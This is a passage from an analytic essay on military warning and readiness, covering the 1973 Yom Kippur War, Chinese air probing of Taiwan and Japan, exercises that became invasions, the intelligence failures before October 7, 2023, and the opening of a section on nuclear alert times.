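The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Center for Israel Education (2014) summarizes the commission's finding that Israel had received warnings of an imminent war from various sources, especially on October 4 and 5. The commission blamed the concept and the way military intelligence clung to it. Its partial report of April 1, 1974 called for the removal of Zeira, his deputy and the head of the Egyptian desk, and Elazar also lost his post. To end military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates, the commission recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry build up their own analysis and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser.

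The commission did not rule on the responsibility of Meir and Dayan as ministers, so it dealt mostly with judging the evidence, one of the four steps between a sign and a response. Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War* describes the controversy that followed, in which Meir resigned and her government fell. Later writers have paid more attention to the decision than the commission did. Even's study faults Elazar and Dayan for not asking what would happen if the regular army could not hold, a question that did not depend on how likely Zeira thought war was.

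### The decision under the break-even rule

If each of the 200,000 reservists cost 50 dollars a day in pay, supplies and lost work, full mobilization would have cost 10 million dollars a day. Egypt had announced that its exercise would end on October 7, so a call-up on October 5 might have lasted three days before Israel reviewed it, and cost 30 million dollars.

Shargil and Landau, in a dispatch for the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, quoted the finance minister's wartime estimate that the fighting had so far cost about a billion dollars. Israel State Archives puts the dead at about 2,656 soldiers. If earlier mobilization would have saved a quarter of the money and 500 of those lives, and each life is valued at a million dollars, the loss avoided, L, is $750 million. The call-up was then worth its $30 million cost if the chance of war within the three days exceeded 30 / 750, or 4%. Counting only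 the money saved, the threshold is 12%.

Egypt's repeated call-ups made the probability of an attack hard to judge. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate, even for an event that has never happened. It adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. After 22 call-ups without an attack, the estimated chance that the next would bring war was 1/24, also about 4%. If Israel had answered all 22 with three days of full mobilization, it would have spent 660 million dollars, nearly as much as it stood to save. An Israeli officer who knew only that Egypt was exercising again could reasonably have decided for or against mobilizing.

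By the morning of October 5, the Israelis knew much more than that. If the Soviet Union was twenty times as likely to evacuate its advisers' families before a war as at other times, the evacuation alone raised the chance of war from about 4% to 47%. Elazar thought war was less likely than peace, so his estimate could have been anywhere below 50%, but a 15% chance would have been enough to justify a call-up on either calculation.

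His decision makes sense only if he thought L was small. A general who expects the regular army to stop the enemy with few extra losses might value early mobilization at 50 million dollars, and he should then wait until the chance of war passes 60%. The most harmful error on October 5 may therefore have been overestimating the strength of the Israeli line, on which military intelligence was not the authority.

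Dayan's worry about diplomatic damage counts as a cost of mobilizing. Standing down carried a 47% chance of losing $750 million, an expected cost of about $350 million. The diplomatic damage from a call-up would have had to exceed $320 million to justify waiting. It could have been that large if mobilizing had put American arms supplies at risk, since Israel came to depend on them within days. But the United States was worried about an Israeli attack, and Israel could have ordered a call-up and promised not to strike, as it did on October 6.

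Mobilizing early might also have prevented the war. Marwan thought Sadat might call off the attack if news reports proved that Israel knew his plan, and Zamir suggested publishing such reports. If Sadat had been deterred, the episode would have looked like a second Blue-White, and Zeira would have seemed right again.

To have every unit in place when the attack began, Israel had to start mobilizing by the early afternoon of October 4. The evidence became strong only after that deadline. The Soviet evacuation began that night, and a call-up on the morning of October 5 would have left about 28 hours instead of the planned 48, enough to bring forward some of the reserves but not all of them.

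A government can take smaller measures without strong evidence. When Dayan sent a brigade to the Golan on September 26, he had a vague warning that gave no date and that his own experts rejected. The move called up no reservists and disrupted no one's work, and Brookings credits it with saving the Israeli position on the heights.

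## Readiness that wears out and attackers who probe it

The brigade Dayan sent to the Golan had to stay ready for only ten days before the war began. A defender that expects an attack sometime in the next ten years cannot keep its forces that ready. Crews on alert lose sleep and have little time to practice anything else. Jets use up the flying hours allowed between engine overhauls, and ships need months in dock. Units therefore take turns, and at any moment much of a force is resting, under repair or in training.

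In *Military Readiness*, Betts (1995) asks what a force is ready for, by when, and with which units. According to Powell's summary, operational readiness (the ability to fight immediately) competes for money with structural readiness (the number of organized units, which need time in a crisis to prepare for combat). *Get Real on Military Readiness*, written for War on the Rocks by a former commander of the US Navy's Fleet Forces Command, uses Betts's ideas to define readiness as a relation between a military objective and the time available to generate the forces for it. A fighter wing that can launch two jets within minutes may still be unready for a month of war, and launching those two jets every day can make it less ready.

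### How many units keep one in place

The number of units needed to always keep one on station is the length of the whole cycle divided by the time each unit spends there. Suppose a navy wants a ship permanently off a disputed coast. Each ship spends six months in repair, six in training and six deployed, and the voyages out and back take two of the deployed months. Each ship is on station for 4 months out of 18, so the navy needs 18 / 4, or 4.5 ships.

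With nine such ships, the navy can keep two on station. In an emergency it could send the three ships in training to join the three already deployed, and have six there for a while. Those six would then all need repairs at about the same time, leaving only three ships, just out of dock and not yet trained. An opponent who can provoke the emergency and then wait can attack at a better time than the normal rotation would have offered.

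Aircraft are even harder to keep in place. To keep two fighters on patrol around the clock, with each three-hour flight providing two hours of patrol, an air force must make 24 flights a day, or about 26,000 flying hours a year. If each jet can fly 200 hours a year, the patrol requires about 130 jets.

Air forces therefore keep a few armed jets on the ground with their crews nearby, and launch, or "scramble", them when an unknown aircraft approaches. *Just in Case Just in Time* (2023), a US Army War College paper, describes the general choice as holding forces fully ready in case a crisis comes or having them ready just in time for it. Scrambling is a cheap form of "just in time", but it lets the opponent decide how often the defender's jets fly.

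### Taiwan's scrambles

China claims Taiwan as its territory and regularly sends military aircraft into the island's air defense identification zone, an area outside its airspace where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In October 2020 the defense minister, Yen De-fa, told parliament that the air force had scrambled 2,972 times against Chinese aircraft that year, according to Inquirer's *Taiwan says has spent almost $900 million scrambling against China this year*. He put the cost at T$25.5 billion (US$886 million), which works out to about US$300,000 per scramble.

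The extra cost of one more scramble was probably much lower. Later that month, the air force's chief of staff said Chinese incursions had raised jet maintenance costs by T$470 million (Taipei Times, 2020). Spread over the same scrambles, that is about 5,500 dollars each, though it leaves out fuel and crews. The larger figure may include costs the air force would have paid anyway. The break-even rule uses the extra cost, which lies somewhere between the two figures.

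Air force officials told the South China Morning Post that the rapid rise in Chinese flights had also upset their maintenance budgets, which they usually planned two years ahead. In 2023 Taiwan signed deals worth 419 million dollars for spare parts and aviation materials, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The military's fuel budget for 2024 rose by 55%, to about T$11 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Mainland China's sorties around Taiwan force island to push military fuel budget*.

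By then Taiwan had stopped answering every flight with a fighter. Chang Che-ping, the deputy defense minister, described the change to legislators in March 2021 (Taipei Times, 2021). At first the air force sent fighters each time. Later it sent slower aircraft when China did, and finally it tracked most flights with ground-based missile units. "We are considering the war of attrition issue," he said.

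The change probably reduced Taiwan's safety only slightly. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and a jet flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers half of that in a little over four minutes. A fighter waiting on the runway could hardly get there sooner, whereas a missile crew can follow the intruder from the ground. But scrambling a fighter also shows that Taiwan contests the airspace, and a missile unit that switches on its radar may reveal its position and frequencies.

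Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a Taiwanese defense institute, suggested that the air force keep its intercepts but make them less predictable by varying how often it launched and how many jets it sent, according to the Taipei Times (2021). An observer then learns less from each response, as with randomized patrols.

China has since flown less. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counts 232 Chinese sorties (single flights by one aircraft) around Taiwan that month, down from 318 in October 2025 and 543 in October 2024. Of these 232 sorties, 111 came on five days of what Taiwan calls joint combat readiness patrols, in which aircraft and warships operate together. There were no flights on seven days, three during China's National Day holiday and four as a typhoon approached, so leave and weather probably explain the gaps. ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves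 de guerra chinas* (2026) reports 2,335 aircraft for the year to early November, about 49% fewer than in the same period of 2025.

Fewer flights do not necessarily mean less pressure. The same report describes a growing Chinese presence at sea and gives the year's highest daily count of aircraft, 49 in the 24 hours to the morning of November 3. 黃俊凱 (2026), in *共軍11月4度聯合警巡 投票日未見共機*, added up Taiwan's daily reports for November 1 to 29 and found 317 sorties. Thirty aircraft flew on November 27, the day before Taiwan's local elections. None flew on election day, but nine Chinese warships stayed near the island.

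Regular patrols also make the start of a real attack harder to recognize. Suppose that an attack on Taiwan would certainly begin with what looked like another joint patrol. Patrols took place on 5 of October's 31 days, so seeing one could raise the chance of an attack that day by a factor of about six at most. In the break-even example, a sign had to raise it more than sevenfold to justify a day of full alert. If China flew only one patrol a month, the factor would be about 30, which would justify the alert. Each additional patrol therefore makes the others less informative. The analyst Derek Grossman similarly told the International Business Times that Japan's routine intercepts make it harder to tell whether "this time is different".

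### Japan's scrambles and drones over Poland

Japan scrambled fighters 1,168 times in the year to March 2017, its highest annual total since 1958. Oguro (2018), in *Ensuring Japan's Future Air Security*, notes that this took 2,336 fighter launches, and that scrambles against Chinese aircraft had risen from an average of 37 a year in the mid-2000s to 560 a year. Burke, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *China's Military Activities in the East China Sea*, found that the scrambles took time away from combat training and doubted that Japan could keep pace with China's larger fleet. They suggested having ground-based air defense units do more of the tracking.

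The Japan Times (2021) reported, citing government sources, that Japan would now scramble only when Chinese aircraft threatened to enter its airspace. It had scrambled against them 331 times in the first nine months of the fiscal year, down from 523 a year earlier. The defense ministry denied any change. "We are on watch 24 hours, 365 days," a spokesman told Stars and Stripes. In April 2025, Japan's top officer, General Yoshida Yoshihide, said openly that he wanted fewer scrambles even if the same number of aircraft came, according to The Diplomat (2025).

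Scrambles have since risen sharply, with Japan's Joint Staff counting 442 from April to September 2026, up from 265 in the same months of 2025. About 65% of the 2026 scrambles were against Chinese aircraft and 34% against Russian ones. In October Japan scrambled 94 times against Chinese aircraft, nearly four times as often as a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Japan scrambled jets 94 times over Chinese aircraft*, while flights around Taiwan fell by 27%. Scramble counts depend on Japan's rules as well as on China's flights, so they alone cannot show how much of the rise came from China.

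Drones make probing cheaper. On November 12, 2026, a drone that Japan presumed to be Chinese flew between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni in the morning, and another flew back in the afternoon. Japan sent up fighters, and *共軍30機「環台」侵擾 2無人機「穿梭」台日間水道* (吳賜山, 2026) points out how unequal the costs were.

NATO had faced the same problem over Poland on the night of September 9, 2025, when about 20 Russian drones crossed the border and allied fighters shot down a few. Many of the drones were probably foam and plywood decoys that cost around 10,000 dollars each, while a modern air-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand. The damage a drone might do matters more to the defender than its price. If one drone in ten carries a warhead that would cause 5 million dollars of damage, the expected loss per drone is 500,000 dollars, and a 400,000-dollar missile is worth firing. If the attacker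 doubles the number of decoys, the expected loss falls to about 260,000 dollars, and the missile is no longer worth firing. The defender then needs a cheaper weapon, such as a gun or an interceptor drone, or a way to tell which drones are decoys.

### Exercises that turn into wars

A large exercise, like a patrol, makes the warning signs of an attack harder to recognize, and it also puts an army in position for one. Egypt's repeated maneuvers before the 1973 war did both. In June 1968 Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia for an exercise called Šumava and were slow to leave when it ended. Further exercises kept Soviet and allied forces near the borders through the summer, and they invaded on the night of August 20.

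Georgia in 2008 is a less certain case. Russia finished an exercise in the North Caucasus, Kavkaz-2008, on August 2, and some of the troops stayed near the Georgian border. Large-scale fighting began five days later. An EU-commissioned inquiry found that the fighting began with Georgia's shelling of Tskhinvali, the main town of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, after a long period of provocations. The exercise may therefore not have been cover for a planned attack. But whatever Moscow intended, it left Russian units able to enter South Ossetia quickly, which shortened Georgia's warning time.

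Russia massed roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, called it an exercise and announced a withdrawal in late April, though much of the equipment stayed. The buildup looked like a false alarm. When troops gathered again that autumn, American and British officials warned of an invasion, and by February they were repeating the warning in public almost every day. Russia denied planning an invasion, announced that some units were going home, and extended a joint exercise in Belarus that was due to end on February 20. On February 24, troops from that exercise drove towards Kyiv.

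The American warnings were right, but people still had reasons to dispute them. In late January Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. In his view, the cost of staying on alert included money leaving the country, and Russia could impose that cost without attacking. Ukraine did not order a general mobilization until the day of the invasion. It did move many of its aircraft and air defense units shortly before the first strikes, a less disruptive step that did not require certainty about the date.

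The most useful signs of an invasion are those that exercises rarely produce. Troops, tanks and fuel appear in both, but an army rarely sets up field hospitals near a border for training, and it usually goes home on schedule. Suppose that one exercise in 20 overruns its announced end, while half of all disguised invasions do. An overrun then multiplies the odds of war by ten, far more than another convoy would.

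The attacker's readiness wears out too. Russia could not have kept well over 100,000 soldiers in the field for many months without relieving them, so the buildup had to end in an attack, a rotation or a withdrawal. A defender who can see that deadline needs to stay on high alert only until it passes. But the attacker can repeat the buildup, as Russia did, and each time the defender has to go on alert again.

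### What the prober pays

Probing can be expensive in absolute terms. Taiwan's armed forces estimate that China spent 21 billion dollars on exercises around Taiwan and in the western Pacific in 2024, nearly 40% more than in 2023, according to Taiwan News. That is about 9% of China's official defense budget. Chinese aircraft made nearly 12,000 sorties and flew 37,000 hours that year. Researchers tracked ships and aircraft and calculated the cost of fuel and other expenses (Taipei Times, 2025). Four experts Reuters consulted about the estimate for 2023 called the method feasible but partly guesswork, according to Prothom Alo's *China spent $15.3b on Pacific exercises in 2023, internal Taiwan estimates show*.

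The figure covers far more than flights meant to wear Taiwan down, and China would have paid for some of the training anyway. Even so, it is more than 20 times what Taiwan reported spending on scrambles in 2020. China's advantage is its larger fleet, which lets it spread the wear over more aircraft and crews.

Probes can also help the defender. They give its pilots practice against real opponents, a benefit that Alert 5's *RAND says JASDF faces obstacles to match Chinese air activity* mentions alongside the lost training time. They let the defender record the prober's routes, formations and radio traffic, although the prober also learns how the defender responds. They also give governments a reason to spend on defense. Burke and colleagues report that Japan responded to Chinese pressure by stationing forces on islands near the disputed Senkakus and setting up an air wing in Okinawa.

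Probing tends to wear a defender down more than it strengthens it over the first months or years, when a small air force answers every flight with one of its own and has already fixed its budget for spare parts. Taiwan was in that position in 2020. Once a defender tracks most flights from the ground, each probe costs the prober more than the defender, and the defender has time to buy equipment and train crews. This strengthening takes years, so it favors defenders with money and allies, and a prober who plans to attack soon can ignore it.

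The difficulty of telling a probe from an attack does not fade in the same way, because it depends on how often probes come rather than on the resources the defender uses to respond. It is most dangerous where a patrol could turn into an attack without further preparation, as with a sudden missile strike. It matters less for an invasion across the Taiwan Strait, which would require more ships and troops than China assembles for routine patrols.

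Drones could give the advantage back to the prober, since they need no pilot on board and cost less to fly. A defender that answers them with crewed fighters returns to the position Taiwan was in before 2021. Oguro proposed in 2018 that Japan use its own drones for scrambles, and Su suggested something similar for Taiwan in 2021.

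## The October 7, 2023 attack on Israel

Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel at 6:29 a.m. on October 7, 2023, a Saturday and the Jewish holiday of Simchat Torah. The attack came fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began, and it again took Israel by surprise. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had been picking up unusual signs for more than nine hours before the attack. Israel's leaders in 1973 had argued over calling up 200,000 reservists, but the commanders awake that night in 2023 had much less disruptive options, such as waking the soldiers already at the border, and they used very few of them.

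### A border watched from a distance

In 2021 Israel finished a barrier about 65 kilometers long around Gaza. It had a steel fence about six meters high, an underground wall against tunnels, sensors, radar, cameras and remotely operated machine guns. Young women doing their military service watched the camera feeds from control rooms. Two companies of these lookouts worked at the Nahal Oz base, close to the fence.

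The barrier changed how the army defended the border. *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024), an investigation for the newspaper Israel Hayom that relies heavily on unnamed officers, reports that the army concentrated on the strip between its two fences and operated much less on the Gaza side. Hamas's men could then come almost up to the fence. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, later found that Israel had overestimated the barrier's strength, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025).

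The Gaza Division, which guards this border, had 671 soldiers over the holiday, according to *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, Ynet's account of the army's inquiry. That is about ten per kilometer, and they could not all have been on guard at once. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that army planners expected a ground invasion to cross at up to eight points. With eight crossings, there would have been about 84 soldiers for each. But about 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, which leaves about six soldiers for each breach.

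On October 5, two days before the attack, the army moved two commando companies from the Gaza area to the West Bank, where it feared an escalation. This comes from a reconstruction by the journalist Avi Issacharoff (2026) for Yedioth Ahronoth and Ynet, which El Balad News summarized in Arabic.

### What the lookouts reported

Amit Yerushalmi, a lookout who left the army about a month before the attack, told a civilian commission of inquiry that about 30 trucks of armed men drove along the fence three times a day, staying 300 meters away and stopping at every position. "We reported everything," she said. Lookouts also saw Hamas flying drones and watching Israeli troops from observation posts, according to Assabeel's *هكذا خدعت حماس الاحتلال قبيل "طوفان الأقصى"* (2026), an Arabic summary of an article by Amos Harel in Haaretz. A veteran lookout at another base warned senior officers that an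 attack was imminent, and one of them threatened to discipline her if she kept bothering him with "false alarms".

Accounts differ on what became of these reports. Eyal Eshel, whose daughter Roni died at her post in Nahal Oz, said that nobody analyzed them. Intelligence officials told Ilnai that they took the reports seriously but saw no change in Hamas's routine. Another unnamed source said that Hamas began with one truck, then sent ten, and eventually 30 every morning, until everyone was used to it. These accounts can all be true. If a routine grows slowly enough, an officer who compares each day's convoy with the previous day's finds no change. Axelsson feared that intruders might train a computer's anomaly detector in the same way.

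In 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, named it "Jericho Wall", and dismissed it as unrealistic. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, first heard of the plan two weeks into the war. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant known as V. in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch, warned the Gaza Division's intelligence officer that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. He replied that her scenario sounded imaginary. Three weeks before the attack, the unit described exercises in which Hamas practiced seizing villages and taking hostages. That report went to the division but not to Southern Command, the regional headquarters above it.

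In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defense research institute, Hanauer and Connell (2024) blame leaders more than intelligence collectors. They argue that junior analysts made the right connections and their superiors refused to see them. That seems fair for the months before the attack, when V. knew about both the plan and the exercises. It fits the night before the attack less well, because no intelligence officer proposed raising the alert then.

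During the summer of 2023, Hamas organized riots at the fence on Fridays, and its men used them as cover to attach explosives to the barrier. The riots also gave Hamas a chance to study how the army responded to trouble and to watch it lower its alert when a protest ended. A deal that Egypt and Qatar brokered in late September stopped the riots. On Friday, October 6, the border was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. Some commanders brought their children to spend the holiday on base, and others got away for the first time in weeks.

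### The night by the clock

At about 9 p.m., the Shin Bet told the division and the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, that Hamas was activating Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Most of the cards belonged to the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force, and the Shin Bet could track them because of a secret operation. The Jerusalem Post reports that intelligence officials spent the next two and a half hours reassuring commanders that this had happened many times before.

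Around midnight another sign came in. Someone had activated the emergency underground command post of Muhammad Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing. Fabian reports in *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* that the army sent a surveillance drone from the West Bank to find out whether Deif was there but could not tell. Finkelman and his intelligence officer considered three possibilities: a minor attack, an exercise, or a raid by a few dozen men at most. They planned a fuller discussion for 10 a.m., but at 2:30 a.m. Finkelman moved it up to 3 a.m.

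At 1:00 the Shin Bet reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations but also showing restraint. At 3:03 it told the other security services that several Hamas brigades were activating their SIM cards and that, with other signs, this "could point to Hamas offensive activity". Issacharoff puts this message at 3:06.

Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, describes what Halevi did that night, mostly from unnamed sources in his office and Southern Command. Halevi was at home when his bureau chief telephoned at 3:20 and said that every intelligence official thought Hamas was in its normal routine. While he waited to speak to Finkelman, Halevi wrote on a sheet of paper, "Do not think this is nothing." Their call began at 3:30 and lasted about half an hour, though The Jerusalem Post puts its start at 4:00. Finkelman reported that the services rated the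 chance of an attack in the next few hours as close to zero.

Halevi worried about a landing on Zikim beach and a raid through a tunnel that the army had already found and booby-trapped. He approved another drone, asked for troops at both places and told Finkelman to "receive the morning forcefully". It did not occur to him that the whole Nukhba force might invade.

Finkelman then recalled his brigade commanders. He let the battalion commanders stay on leave, on the advice of the Gaza Division's commander, Avi Rosenfeld. The Shin Bet sent a team of about a dozen fighters to the border. Rosenfeld told his brigades to stay away from the fence in the morning, in case Hamas had planted a bomb there or meant to fire a missile at a patrol. Hamas began firing rockets at 6:29 a.m.

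### Why each sign looked harmless

Hamas had activated a similar number of SIM cards in the same season a year earlier, and earlier activations had turned out to be exercises. Israelis explained the activity at the command posts differently. News had leaked from a cabinet meeting the week before that Israel was considering killing Hamas leaders, so Deif had a reason to hide. The other signs, which security officials cleared for publication only in November 2026, included men uncovering rocket-launching shafts and movements in Hamas's anti-tank units. A group that expected an Israeli strike might do both.

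Each explanation was reasonable, but they did not fit together well. Fear of a strike explains why Deif went underground, but not why commandos would turn on phones with Israeli SIM cards, which Hamas had acquired for operations inside Israel. An exercise explains the phones, but it is a weaker explanation for Deif's move underground.

The officers also looked for the signs in Southern Command's warning model for a Nukhba raid, a list of things that should happen together before one. According to Ilnai (2024), the key sign was that the fighters would enter tunnels near the fence and their phones would disappear from the network. Around 3 a.m. Finkelman heard that the phones were still on the network. Most of the fighters did not know about the attack until about 4 a.m., when they received the order during prayers in the mosques. They then crossed above ground with their phones. The army's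 inquiry casts doubt on part of this account, because it found that Unit 8200 did not track lower-ranking fighters and had no location data for their phones.

The silence was also misleading because, Issacharoff reports, one of the army's most important collection systems was out of order from about 11:22 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. The base had no technician on hand, and the one on call did not set out until 3:15 a.m. Some senior officers knew about the fault, but others did not and may have been reassured by the silence. At around 2 a.m., a report that Hamas's rocket commander had moved to an emergency site arrived in an email that nobody opened.

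Different headquarters followed different parts of Hamas. The division covered the Nukhba and the anti-tank units, Southern Command covered the rockets and senior commanders such as Deif, and the Shin Bet ran its own monitoring. No single officer had all the information, and the army's inquiry concluded that someone who did would probably have issued an alert. In Fabian's more limited version of the finding, commanders might have raised the alert for a pinpoint attack but not for a war.

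How strongly a combination of warning signs points to an attack depends partly on whether the signs are independent. If five independent signs each appeared by chance on one night in ten, all five would coincide about once in 270 years. But one cause, such as a Hamas alert, can produce them all. If Hamas went on such an alert twice a year without attacking, and attacked once in ten years after showing the same signs, one of 21 such nights in a decade would precede an attack. That is a chance of about 5%, far above "close to zero" but far below certainty. Nobody has published how many other nights looked like October 6, and inquiries that begin with the attack tend to overlook nights when the same signs appeared and no attack followed.

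### The price of a visible alert

The commanders wanted to prepare unnoticed because Hamas watched Israeli troop movements, and a sudden burst of activity might reveal that Israel could see the SIM cards. The Shin Bet also feared that Hamas would misread Israeli preparations as an attack and strike first.

At 3:30 a.m., Shlomi Binder, then head of the army's operations division, told a senior air force officer about the signs and asked him to do nothing conspicuous. The officer went back to sleep and woke at 6:30 to the sirens. Oded Basiuk, Binder's superior, ordered preparations to be "as cautious as possible" to protect the sources. Israel National News, citing Channel 12, reports that the instructions ruled out moving tanks and scrambling aircraft. Both men's orders appear in press accounts of material the army has not published in full.

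According to Ilnai (2026), Halevi had spent years working out how to use secret information without giving it away. As head of operations in military intelligence, he had seen Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, shut down its channels after Israel reacted to what was said on them. He helped create a method in which an appointed officer in each region passed intelligence to the field, sometimes only in part. The SIM cards were one of the few good sources in Gaza and had taken years to set up. One former senior officer thinks Halevi cared less about protecting them than about keeping control of his subordinates.

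Israel faced the same problem in 1973, when Zeira kept the warning system in Egypt switched off partly because he feared that the Egyptians would discover it. The Agranat Commission wrote that sources lose all value if concern for them outweighs the willingness to use them. Ilnai found no written doctrine, in 1973 or since, for choosing between protecting a source and using it.

The break-even rule can show when secrecy justifies waiting. Each life is again valued at $1 million. If the SIM cards were worth $200 million and a visible alert had a 20% chance of exposing them, the alert had an expected cost of $40 million, even if moving the troops was free. It might have saved 20 lives in the small raid the officers had in mind, so it was not worth ordering even if that raid was certain. In a mass invasion it might have saved 500 lives, which would have made it worth ordering if the chance of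 invasion was above 8%.

Officers could have woken the soldiers inside their bases, handed out ammunition and telephoned the battalion commanders without Hamas seeing much. If these steps cost 100,000 dollars and would have saved ten lives in a small raid, they were worth taking at any chance of a raid above 1%. On these numbers, secrecy justified leaving the tanks where they were, but not letting the garrison sleep. The army's inquiry similarly found that the army could have improved readiness without compromising its sources.

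Even some of the quiet measures that commanders ordered were not carried out. No force went to the tunnel. Finkelman sent no reinforcements to Zikim beach because he found that a squad routinely went there each morning. Nineteen people died at the beach that day. Air force and operations staff did not regard an order to move an aircraft closer to Gaza as urgent, and got to it at about eight, 90 minutes after the attack began. Similarly, in March 2023, Halevi ordered roadblocks to stop an infiltrator from Lebanon, and the troops set them up too late. Orders that stress caution may give the people who receive them little sense of urgency.

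### Blinding the watchers

Hamas opened the attack by firing 3,889 rockets, according to the army's count, and sent 57 drones. Some of the drones dropped explosives on the cameras, communications masts and remotely operated guns along the fence. With many screens dark and the radio and telephone links failing, commanders could not see where the attackers were crossing. Hamas fighters then broke into the bases where lookouts watched the border. They overran Nahal Oz, where many of the lookouts died, and entered the division's headquarters at Re'im.

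Remote surveillance lets a few people guard a long border, because one lookout can cover ground that would otherwise need several patrols. An attacker who cuts the link therefore leaves all of that ground unwatched at once. A neighboring camera is a good backup against chance breakdowns, but an attacker with dozens of drones can disable both cameras on the day of the attack.

The dark screens were themselves a warning, but it came when the attackers were already at the fence. Soldiers who were awake and in position could still have seen them. Hamas had tried the tactic before on a smaller scale. Shortly before Sukkot, a week earlier, snipers shot out two cameras at one position, and the army repaired them. Whatever its purpose, that shooting could have shown Hamas that the cameras were easy to hit.

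The army was also slow to understand what was happening. Israel National News reports that even after the attack began, Halevi first asked the division commander about a possible tunnel. Hamas did not use tunnels to cross the border. In Ynet's account of the inquiry, the investigators complained that they had no location data that day either, although thousands of attackers used phones and radios inside Israel for hours.

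### What the inquiries found

The army published its findings on February 27, 2025, and the Shin Bet published a summary a few days later. The army admitted a "complete failure" to protect civilians. It found no negligence on the night itself and blamed a rigid mindset, above all the belief that Hamas did not want war. The Shin Bet acknowledged that it had obtained versions of the invasion plan in 2018 and 2022 without treating them as a real threat. It also criticized the government's policy of buying calm with Qatari money, some of which it said reached Hamas's military wing. Qatar denied this. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu blamed the Shin Bet's chief for not waking him.

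The army had reasons to be lenient in investigating itself, and its probes did not examine political decisions. Its follow-up review, published in November 2025, listed six failures, including its neglect of the Jericho Wall plan and its decision-making on the night, according to Wattan News Agency's *بعد 3 سنوات على هجوم 7 أكتوبر.. نتنياهو يماطل* (2026). A civilian commission had blamed both Netanyahu and the security chiefs in 2024, but it could not compel anyone to testify or hand over secret documents.

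Only a state commission of inquiry, such as the Agranat Commission, has those powers. The president of the Supreme Court appoints its members, which is one reason Netanyahu resisted it for three years. In July 2026 his coalition instead passed the first reading of a bill for a six-member committee (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). After the October election, the new parliament approved a rival bill for a state commission in a preliminary reading on November 25, by 65 votes to 50. The commission would have five members and have to submit an interim report within a year (Karmel, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*). On December 4, Netanyahu offered to accept a state commission under an agreed judge as part of a unity government, according to The Times of Israel. As of that date,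 Israel had neither a new government nor a commission.

### Fatigue, belief, secrecy and numbers

The lookouts noticed the convoys and the Shin Bet noticed the SIM cards, so tired watchers do not explain the failure. If Assabeel is right that lookouts changed places every four hours, they watched for far longer than the half hour in which laboratory subjects begin to miss signals. But the lookouts complain that they reported threats and nobody acted.

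The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is better, though thin. According to a second-hand account, one officer called a lookout's warnings false alarms. Ilnai (2024) also reports that one night earlier in 2023, Rosenfeld put his whole sector on high alert, with commandos in ambush and attack helicopters in the air, for a raid that never came. Months later, when the SIM cards were active, he did not do the same. The false alarm may have made him hold back, but the intelligence services had told him in October that no attack was coming, which would explain his choice just as well.

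The fixed belief about Hamas explains more than anything else. It led commanders to interpret the SIM cards as a sign of an exercise and to imagine an attack by a few dozen men at most. It also influenced decisions made long before that night. Hanauer and Connell describe how leaders moved intelligence resources from Gaza to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, and the same priorities left few soldiers at the fence. All the services shared the belief, so their agreement at 3 a.m. was weaker evidence than it seemed to Finkelman. Hamas had encouraged the belief by staying out of earlier fighting and making the September deal.

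Secrecy, unlike the belief, explains why the army did so little about the small raid it considered possible. The evidence for secrecy's influence is fairly strong because it includes Basiuk's order as well as the memories of unnamed officers.

Troop levels limited what any alert could have achieved. If Halevi had ordered one at 3:30, the division would still have had 671 soldiers against 5,500 attackers, with under three hours to bring in more. Soldiers at their posts would have killed more attackers and given villages some warning, but the army's investigators claimed only that an alert might have disrupted the invasion. Stopping it at the fence would have required a larger garrison before the holiday began, when the border was quiet and the SIM cards had barely started to come on.

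## Nuclear forces kept on alert

In 2023 Israel's commanders had nearly three and a half hours between the Shin Bet's last message and Hamas's first rockets. A president warned of an attack by intercontinental missiles would have less than half an hour. The United States and Russia have therefore kept nuclear weapons ready to launch at very short notice for more than half a century. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them American or Russian.

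### The minutes available

Governments put these forces on alert because they feared a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. In the 1950s most American weapons were bombs for aircraft based at a few dozen airfields. An enemy that destroyed the aircraft there could hope to escape retaliation, so it had much to gain from a well-timed attack. By 1961 the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, kept about half of them ready to take off within 15 minutes.

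Missiles with several warheads each later made a first strike more attractive. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five missiles. Those ten warheads destroy fifty if the targeted missiles also carry ten each, but only five if they carry one each.

Warning time depends on which sensor picks up the attack and where the missiles come from. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives these figures for American systems of the 1960s and 1970s:

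| Source of warning | Time before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellites that detect the heat of a launch | 25 to 30 minutes |
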